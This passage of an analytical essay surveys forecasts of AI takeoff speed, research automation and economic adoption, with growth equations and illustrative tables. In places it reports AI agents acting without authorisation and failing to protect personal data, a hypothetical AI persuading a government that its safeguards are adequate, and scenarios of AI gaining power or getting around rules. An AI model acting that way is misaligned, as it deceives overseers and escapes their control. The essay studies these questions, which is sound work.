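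They have been more sceptical of companies' own demonstrations. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that Google's "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that Google did not check whether the agents had copied existing code. But they accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, and with little or no human help.

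Reliability is probably the main thing still missing. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* summarises research, also from 2026, which found that agents' reliability lags well behind their accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as failing to protect personal data or acting without authorisation, on 6% and 12% of tasks respectively. Developers have released stronger models since, so these rates may be out of date. But even at 1%, an assistant that handled a hundred tasks a week would commit about one such violation a week, which few banks would accept.

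Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A chess computer wins because it can calculate far more than a person, but in forecasting, they argue, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and a trained team with simple software is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the current human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits, before researchers identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate predictions, and found better ways to combine many forecasts.

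These two predictions are hard to assess in late 2026, partly because they have no deadline and no agreed threshold for "meaningfully". An AI that beat the average forecaster or tied with an expert team would not refute the first one. According to the guide, better AI should also help people forecast, and their mastery of such tools counts as part of human ability. A fair test would require AI and a trained team to forecast the same few hundred events in advance. Persuasion is even harder to test, because experimenters cannot ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves.

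Even if both predictions hold, AI could still become strongly superhuman, since the definition allows for a few exceptions. But it would be less able to gain power by outguessing or outtalking people.

### Tyler Cowen's bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen also expects slow change, but he doesn't assume that AI will have trouble improving. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) writes that he is roughly as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it, but he has doubts about everything else the economy needs.

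If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for medicines but regulators can approve no more drugs than before, patients will get hardly any more new medicines. Cowen argues that such bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he lists energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity among the things that could hold AI back.

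The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a simple example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, and the economy may only double in size. To see how that could happen, suppose people want essays and buildings in fixed proportions. If a share s of all work stays at its old speed and AI makes the rest k times faster, total output grows by a factor of

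1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With half of all work in construction and k = 100, output grows by a factor of 1.98, assuming the spare writers can retrain as builders. Even if writing became a million times faster, output would not quite double.

Cowen adds that slow sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy as the others become more productive, an effect economists call cost disease. Government and the sectors that depend on its money already make up much of the economy, and he expects them to adopt AI late or use it badly. He also borrows the O-ring model, in which a team's worst performer determines how well the whole team does. When people work with AI, he argues, they will soon be the worst performers, and much of the extra intelligence will be wasted.

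He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports that he was still predicting a rise from about 2% to about 2.5% in a recent keynote. He thinks this would make the world very different after a few decades, but an economy that grew at 2.5% instead of 2% would be only about 16% larger after thirty years. He also relies on the long record of American growth staying remarkably close to 2%, although he admits that he cannot fully explain it.

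If Cowen is right about both the technology and the institutions, strongly superhuman AI will probably arrive before deep integration, because models would keep improving while universities and regulators adapted slowly. His bottlenecks would reverse that order only if they slowed AI research more than they slowed ordinary firms. They also depend on people remaining part of the process. A company made up entirely of AI agents would have no people to slow it down, though it would still need electricity, permits and customers. An AI laboratory that automated its own research might need even less from outsiders, perhaps only chips, power and money.

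## Arguments over whether AI research or ordinary work is automated first

A company that automated its own AI research might develop strongly superhuman AI while most offices and warehouses still depended on people. If AI could replace researchers only after it could replace most other workers, deep integration into the economy would be more likely to come first. Forecasters have argued about which order to expect since at least 2018, at first in terms of economic growth and later in terms of particular jobs.

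### Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's reply

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that somewhat weaker AI will transform the economy before the strongest AI exists. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier, and Christiano expects it to be almost as useful. He reasons that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world.

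Christiano called this a slow takeoff. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC, though estimates of output that far back are very rough. Growth of 19% a year would be hard to reach unless AI did a large share of ordinary work, so on Christiano's view AI would probably be well on the way to deep integration into the economy before it became strongly superhuman.

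Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, replied in a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that he expects no such boom. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Yudkowsky thinks a small improvement in design can greatly change the result. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. Likewise, an AI slightly too weak to improve itself might have little effect, while a slightly better one might improve itself far past human ability. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so usefulness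 should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that sudden gains in generality are possible.

He also expects regulation and slow uptake to keep output on trend, for much the same reasons as Cowen. Even with flawless machine translation, for example, laws would still stop firms from hiring across borders. He expects output to leave its trend only once an AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption too, but they think it would stop AI from becoming powerful. Yudkowsky thinks a prototype in a laboratory could be far ahead of anything on sale. If so, strongly superhuman AI could arrive before AI is deeply integrated into the economy, even without a sudden jump in ability.

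Christiano has also put the disagreement in terms of revenue. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they might have earned anything from $10 million to $10 trillion by then. Suppose that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be where the fast takeoff happens. There are six such steps, and every one that AI passes without a takeoff rules out a sixth of the fast view's possibilities. If R is the highest annual revenue so far in dollars, the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of

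6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

AI revenue of $1 billion multiplies the initial odds of slow takeoff by 1.5, revenue of $10 billion by 2, and revenue of $100 billion by 3. Anthropic alone earned $9 to 10 billion in 2025, so someone who started at even odds should now give slow takeoff at least a two-thirds chance.

Critics objected that the fast view doesn't predict revenue, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. People were using machine translation in the 1990s, so almost everyone could have foreseen that AI would earn a few billion dollars somehow. This seems right about small sums. But the fast view would be hard to defend if AI earned tens of trillions without a takeoff, because AI would then have transformed the economy first.

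### Why growth figures may not reveal the order

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that both sides were wrong to focus on economic growth. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks this could come years before growth speeds up. He imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It would be too expensive to replace accountants, but it might still persuade a government that its safeguards were adequate.

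Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not grow rapidly until around 1850. A reader answered that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

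*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that even gradual progress could show up suddenly in the statistics, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.5% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays the same. Total output rises by 4.5% in the first year and 43% in the second, then quadruples in the third. Output therefore doubles within a year without first doubling over four years, even though AI grows at a steady rate.

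Economic growth could look ordinary shortly before a laboratory builds superintelligence, or a few years before AI takes over most of the work in the economy. Which happens sooner depends partly on which jobs AI learns to do first.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for ordinary work first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it takes over research and development (R&D). They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described faster science as one of AI's main benefits.

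Erdil and Barnett argue that research has contributed much less to growth than most people assume. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, bringing the total to about a fifth of the growth. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how.

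They also estimate that a 10% increase in labour raises output by about 6%, which is probably around five times the effect of a 10% increase in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A company with an AI that could do any job would therefore make most of its money from ordinary work.

These figures are better evidence of where AI companies will find customers than of which work AI will take over first. A laboratory may automate its own research to build a better model, even if automated accountants would bring in more money that year. Erdil and Barnett's claims about the difficulty of research are more relevant to the order.

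One analysis took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a survey of American occupations, and judged whether someone could do each by abstract reasoning alone, which it defined to include writing, coding and mathematics. Only 6 qualified, including writing journal articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks did. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the tasks of 12 common research occupations for the analysis, and also classed much of the work as needing physical presence or complex use of computers.

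Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can replace researchers entirely, it could already have replaced most other workers. They expect several waves of automation, with job losses obvious to everyone, before AI fully takes over research. They call this a "general automation explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion".

In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does in around 2045. He thinks people underestimate how much a job involves. Travel agents, for example, spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, so automating the bookings would not automate the job.

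The time between automating different jobs matters as much as the order. If AI can replace accountants in 2035 and researchers in 2045, firms have ten years to adopt automated accountants before research is automated. If the gap is eighteen months, most accountants will probably still be working when AI takes over research, even though AI could already do their jobs.

### Why AI research might still fall first

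Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who matter most to this question. AI researchers handle no tissue samples or toxic chemicals, and most of their experiments are computer programs. The 14 classifications were also the authors' own guesses. For example, the authors counted planning and directing studies as more than abstract reasoning, though a medical scientist could do much of this from a laptop.

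Critics of the essay, such as the AI Futures Project, noted that AI research faces little regulation, and that AI companies know the work well and own detailed records of how their staff do it. If the first automated workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace the best-paid people, and AI researchers are among the best paid. Research also rewards exceptional ability more than most jobs do.

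The most important difference between AI research and ordinary work may be how much failure each can tolerate. If an AI proposes 100 changes to the way a laboratory trains its models and 95 make things worse, the laboratory can test them all, keep the other five and still make excellent progress. An AI that got 95 out of 100 payslips wrong would be useless, and most firms would not accept even five wrong. So an AI might be able to speed up AI research while it was still too unreliable for payroll. Erdil and Barnett's inference doesn't rule this out, because it is about replacing researchers entirely.

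Erdil and Barnett's essay gives partial answers. Even research done entirely on computers requires an AI to use unfamiliar software, work with other people and stay on course through long projects. An AI that could do all this would be useful in most offices. Better programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated parts of research for decades without causing an explosion of discoveries. Testing ideas also takes scarce computing power, so they doubt that automated AI research would speed up progress dramatically on its own.

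The argument from past tools has become weaker. Critics pointed out at the time that AI had only just become good at programming. By February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that models wrote 90% of the code at his company, though he called this a very weak measure because engineers do much besides write code. Research may still be hard to automate because it has no established method to copy and often no agreed sign of success, so it may be further from a model's training data than ordinary work is.

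Another criticism was that an economic comparison misses much of the value of research, since a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to output. Barnett answered that he and Erdil were not belittling technical progress, but thought it depended on much more than formal research, including the infrastructure, tools and workers that turn a discovery into something people can use.

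This answer is reasonable as economics, but it doesn't resolve worries about AI dominance. Even if automating work across the economy raised output more, automating research on AI, chips, hacking and weapons might give a government more power. A government in an arms race might then put its scarce AI workers into those areas before automating ordinary work such as accounting.

### Whether slow uptake reflects slow organisations or missing abilities

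Large companies have used AI for much less of their work than its test scores might suggest. One explanation is that they are slow to change. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls this explanation "cope", a comforting excuse, and says the models cannot do the work.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring people. Companies hire all the time, even though good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones and new employees take months to learn how things are done. An AI could read a company's entire internal correspondence in minutes, and a firm that found one good AI worker could start another thousand copies. Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that human-level AI could fit into an economy straight away, as skilled, enterprising immigrants do. Patel thinks companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on the models if they were as capable as office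 workers.

Patel thinks language models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he reports spending over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts and choose clips from his interviews. He rated the results five out of ten. He writes that a human editor would also have started badly, but would have noticed what the audience liked and improved over six months. Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written instructions for the next. He estimates that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

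Developers also cannot train every skill in advance. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small problem like this tomorrow. She is useful because she can handle such problems without anyone building a training programme for each one.

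Patel put his case to Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Amodei answered that slow diffusion was real, and described "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers can install it easily, but individual programmers and start-ups still adopt such products many months before large companies, which must first consult lawyers, change security permissions and give thousands of people access.

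This is good evidence that organisations cause some of the delay, since the tool is equally capable wherever people use it. But the delay lasted only months. If the same were true of other AI products, slow organisations could not explain why a job remained unautomated for five years. Claude Code is an unusually easy case, though. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, Amodei attributed coding's rapid growth partly to how new technology spreads through society, not only to the models' skill. Hospitals and banks will probably take longer than software firms even with an equally capable tool.

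People disagree about how serious the learning problem still is. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes and a long working memory can replace true learning for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that models that update themselves permanently may be closer than most people assume. Notes should work better for a bookkeeper than for a saxophonist, because a bookkeeper can write down most of what there is to know about a client.

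If missing abilities are the main obstacle to adoption, low use today is weak evidence of how fast firms will adopt AI that has those abilities. Adoption could then be very quick once roughly human-level AI arrived, which makes it more likely that deep integration comes first. But on Patel's account, deep integration and superintelligence could also arrive almost together. Copies of an AI could learn thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, and he thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly without any better algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do.

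One of *AI 2027*'s authors replied that automated AI research would let AI learn on the job sooner. Once AI could do the programming, research would speed up, and an advance that seemed likely in 2032 might arrive before the end of 2028. Patel finds it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects AI to make up for slow learning with far more practice than any person gets. He thinks it will probably automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do. If he is right, slow learning would hold back the automation of ordinary work much more than that of AI research, so strongly superhuman AI could come before AI is deeply integrated into the economy.

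### Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

An automated AI researcher might be very good at improving AI and still be unable to produce a system that could run a hospital. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity*, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that such a researcher would need experience from the outside world, because AI gets good at what it can practise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects a laboratory cut off from the economy to produce models that keep improving on its own tests without becoming much better at real work.

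For most jobs, AI companies have plenty of writing about the job but hardly any record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself. Reed compares learning a job from writing about it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, which writes well about strategy in the board game Dominion but is not very good at playing it. Learning more efficiently from data would not help with jobs for which there are no data.

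Reed also doubts that a laboratory could invent the missing practice. Even in programming, where checking work is comparatively easy, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions to a popular test that automatic graders accept. Checking is harder still when success depends on what other people want. Customers show whether they like a restaurant by going back to it, so the information an AI would need to simulate their choices does not exist until the restaurant opens.

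Amodei is more optimistic that skills will transfer between tasks. The earliest GPT model learned from a narrow collection of writing and did poorly on other kinds of text. Later models trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks they had not been taught, such as estimating house prices from a few examples. He expects trial-and-error training to generalize in the same way as developers add more kinds of tasks, and told Patel that skills were already carrying over from work that a computer can check to work that it cannot. Reed considers this comparison weak, and notes that developers still build many practice tasks one at a time, with an engineer spending perhaps a week on a single failure. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also finds no sign that language models are following the path of AlphaGo, a program that practised only Go until it far surpassed people.

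However, a laboratory might not need to teach its AI every job if it could build one that learned new jobs very quickly. Reed answers that researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. This seems too strong. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company with Erdil to automate work, suggested to Patel that an AI should be able to download a newly released computer game, with no guides to it online, and play it to the end. A laboratory could run that test with hundreds of games and compare learning methods by how quickly each one mastered them. Success would be some evidence that an AI could learn unfamiliar work, though games have clearer rules than hospital work and don't involve treating patients.

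If Reed is right, automated research alone would not make AI strongly superhuman. AI companies would also have to deploy their models across the economy, or recreate parts of it themselves by opening factories and recording what the workers do. Neither would require deep integration first, because an AI could learn from a million workplaces where people still did most of the work and could easily manage without it.

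## Takeoff models: how long the period between human-level and superhuman AI might last

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI would improve once it did much of its own research. Most modelers assume that a laboratory could build strongly superhuman AI this way, though Reed doubts it could do so without a great deal of experience from outside the laboratory. Estimates of how long it would take range from a few months to more than ten years. Nearly all the models leave out the spread of AI through the economy, so a separate model of adoption is needed to estimate whether AI would be deeply integrated before it became strongly superhuman.

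### Research effort, harder ideas and feedback

Most takeoff models adapt an equation that economists use for ordinary technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work one chip can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

g = δ R^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and nobody can make that improvement twice.

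While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI researchers create a feedback, because when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates when

r = λ/β > 1

Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is that r is above 1, because then the extra AI researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. If r is below 1, progress slows down unless companies add chips or people.

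Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their software and never duplicate work, so that λ is 1. With r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research. The laboratory can now run twice as many AI researchers, so they finish in 12 × 1.41 / 2 months, or about 8.5 months. With r = 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much research, so twice as many researchers take more than 14 months.

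| r | Second doubling | Five doublings in total | Fifteen doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 4.6 years | 11 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 7.3 years | 66 years |

*Worked example with a first doubling of 12 months and a fixed stock of chips.*

The middle row meets the condition, but for the first several years it would not look like an explosion to people living through it. The table also shows that the timing depends heavily on how many doublings separate roughly human-level AI from strongly superhuman AI, and nobody has measured that number.

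Companies keep buying chips, so many models multiply software efficiency by training compute and call the product effective compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates are typically too high. These claims make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips more plausible. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and laboratories may have needed a lot of it to discover those algorithms.

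### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures Model

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, was an early attempt to combine these pieces. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson estimated how much effective compute AGI would need from comparisons with the human brain. He split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. The model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

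GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, uses a similar method and predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Both models cover the period after AI takes over all AI research, but the AI Futures Project notes that neither team claims to model that period well. The models are better evidence about when the takeoff period might start than about how long it might last.

The AI Futures Project's own model covers that period in more detail. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Next comes an AI that matches the company's best researcher and makes its human researchers obsolete. The last milestone is superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is at least twice their lead over the median professional. This is close to strongly superhuman capability.

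Automating programming is not enough on its own, because a laboratory soon has more finished code than chips to test it on. The model therefore depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, which lets a researcher get more out of each experiment. Progress then accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

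With the median settings, each doubling of the speed of research would take about 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings get faster. In 17%, they speed up at least as quickly as the project assumed for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. Growth in the supply of chips shortens the takeoff in all of these cases.

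Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, ran it with his own settings and got a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. His own estimates are 30% and 60%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten or a little more.

These figures count from the automated coder, which probably arrives some time before roughly human-level AI, since an AI that can replace the programmers at one company may still be a poor accountant or lawyer. If so, the period from human-level to superhuman AI would be shorter than Lifland's two years. Subtracting one median forecast date from another also does not give the median time between them. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts are about three years apart, but his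 median for the gap is only about 1.25 years, because both forecasts have long tails.

In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added to their takeoff model the time a laboratory needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. They admit that they may have missed other such delays. To allow for this, Halstead gives a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck makes the step from automated coder to top-expert AI last at least six months. Halstead also expects automated work on chips to make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

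The forecasters also say their dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates don't account for the possibility that a government orders a slowdown or companies agree on one.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents a model with eight parameters, which is easier to check than one with 33, many of them guesses. If compute and algorithms keep growing at current rates, the model predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. By 2035, AI efficiency grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million in most simulations, but research output grows by a factor of only 300 to 3,000. The model does not estimate how long a takeoff would last, but it suggests that the result of very rapid automation may not depend on superhuman taste.

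### Why AI must improve in two ways

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

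Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

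The first of these failures is the "weak link" problem in growth theory, the same bottleneck as in The Gradient's economy of essays and buildings. It is why Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti return to the problem in *Past automation and future A.I.* (2026), whose subtitle is "How weak links tame the growth explosion". In Tadepalli's version, research effort cannot exceed

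L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

however much AI labour there is. Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in AI research. If a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and unlimited AI labour can raise research effort at most tenfold. With σ = 0.61, the value in GATE, the maximum is about 370-fold. At 50% automation, the limits are twofold and about sixfold. So the unautomated tasks limit progress a great deal while people still do half the work, but a laboratory may be able to make enormous progress with the last tenth unautomated. It is unclear which assumption about σ is more realistic, because published estimates of how easily AI researchers can replace computing power with labour range from not at all to quite easily.

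Tadepalli measures capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. Some of the growth in time horizons came from more computing power, so Tadepalli attributes only 46% of it to software. The resulting return on research is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

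Efficiency is much closer to the line. Pooling four estimates, Tadepalli finds that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, which is a growth rate of 0.92 in logarithms. Research staff have grown at a rate of 0.86, so

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Other estimates of r in the literature include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more dependable result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of simulations. Learning how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than learning all the other inputs would. One of the four sources implies that efficiency improves by about 9% a year, and another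 implies that it more than triples.

The capability estimate may be too high. It treats 96 test tasks as a fair sample of how long tasks in AI research take, and assumes that an AI can do any task shorter than its time horizon. Many short tasks in a real laboratory, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, may be harder than their length suggests. But the model may underestimate AI that is better than any human researcher, because it counts superhuman taste only as a gain in efficiency. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research.

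### Experiments and the limits of a larger research team

Another large gap in Tadepalli's model is that it includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute that runs their experiments. If a laboratory doubled its AI researchers without adding chips, each would have half as much compute for experiments, or less if the new researchers ran on chips previously used for experiments. Whether that would matter depends on how much they could learn from smaller or better-chosen experiments. Lifland thinks laboratories with abundant AI labour would shift towards research that needs less compute, which is one reason he expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

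More chips would not remove all the delay. Under the basic equation, a laboratory with enough researchers could double its software's efficiency in ten minutes. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined the team, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

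AI research has two limits of this kind. First, a training run consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and learn from each other's results, and copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

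Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once, such as software for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology being researched, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automated research speeds up progress once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

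AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, and still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument casts more doubt on estimates of when the explosion will happen than on whether it will. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. Until someone does this on a large scale, the fastest takeoffs in the models rely on an untested assumption about how much additional agents help.

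Some acceleration is already visible. METR spent months inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

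Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound. Even if r were below 1, progress would jump when AI first took over a large part of the research, then slow down later. A doubling of speed is strong evidence that the feedback exists, but a second and third doubling, each quicker than the last, would be much better evidence that it can sustain itself. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of better software from that of new chips.

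### Which models include adoption

Tadepalli's model includes only AI research. The AI Futures Model includes research, chips and a company's staff, but not the automation of the wider economy. The August update does use revenue, but only to help estimate when the automated coder will arrive. For this, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use their finding that a leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale.

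GATE comes closest to including adoption, because it models automation across the economy. But in models of this kind, AI takes over work mainly when it is capable enough and there is enough compute to run it. They largely leave out delays such as the years a hospital may spend on contracts, training and legal questions.

Leaving out adoption can also distort estimates of how long takeoff will last. Lifland raises his chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%, partly because automated factories and chip designers would give AI labs more compute. Rapid integration would therefore speed up takeoff, leaving less time for integration to finish before AI becomes strongly superhuman.

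### Comparing the takeoff period with the speed of adoption

A simple calculation can put the two processes side by side. Let s(t) be the share of the economy's cognitive and operational work that runs through AI in year t, and suppose it follows the S-shaped curve

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the share reaches 50% and k sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years. Suppose the share is 10% when roughly human-level AI arrives. The table gives the share when the takeoff period ends and AI becomes strongly superhuman.

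| Time from 10% to 90% | k | Two-year takeoff | Four-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.22 | 15% | 21% | 50% |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 21% | 39% | 90% |
| 5 years | 0.88 | 39% | 79% | over 99% |

*All inputs are illustrative and are not estimates of how fast adoption will be.*

With a two-year takeoff, strongly superhuman AI arrives before deep integration in every row. Even the five-year climb in adoption, which would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, leaves most work being done without AI at that point. With a ten-year takeoff, the slowest row barely reaches half of all work, and the other two easily pass it. Deep integration also requires the economy to depend on AI, so passing half is not quite enough.

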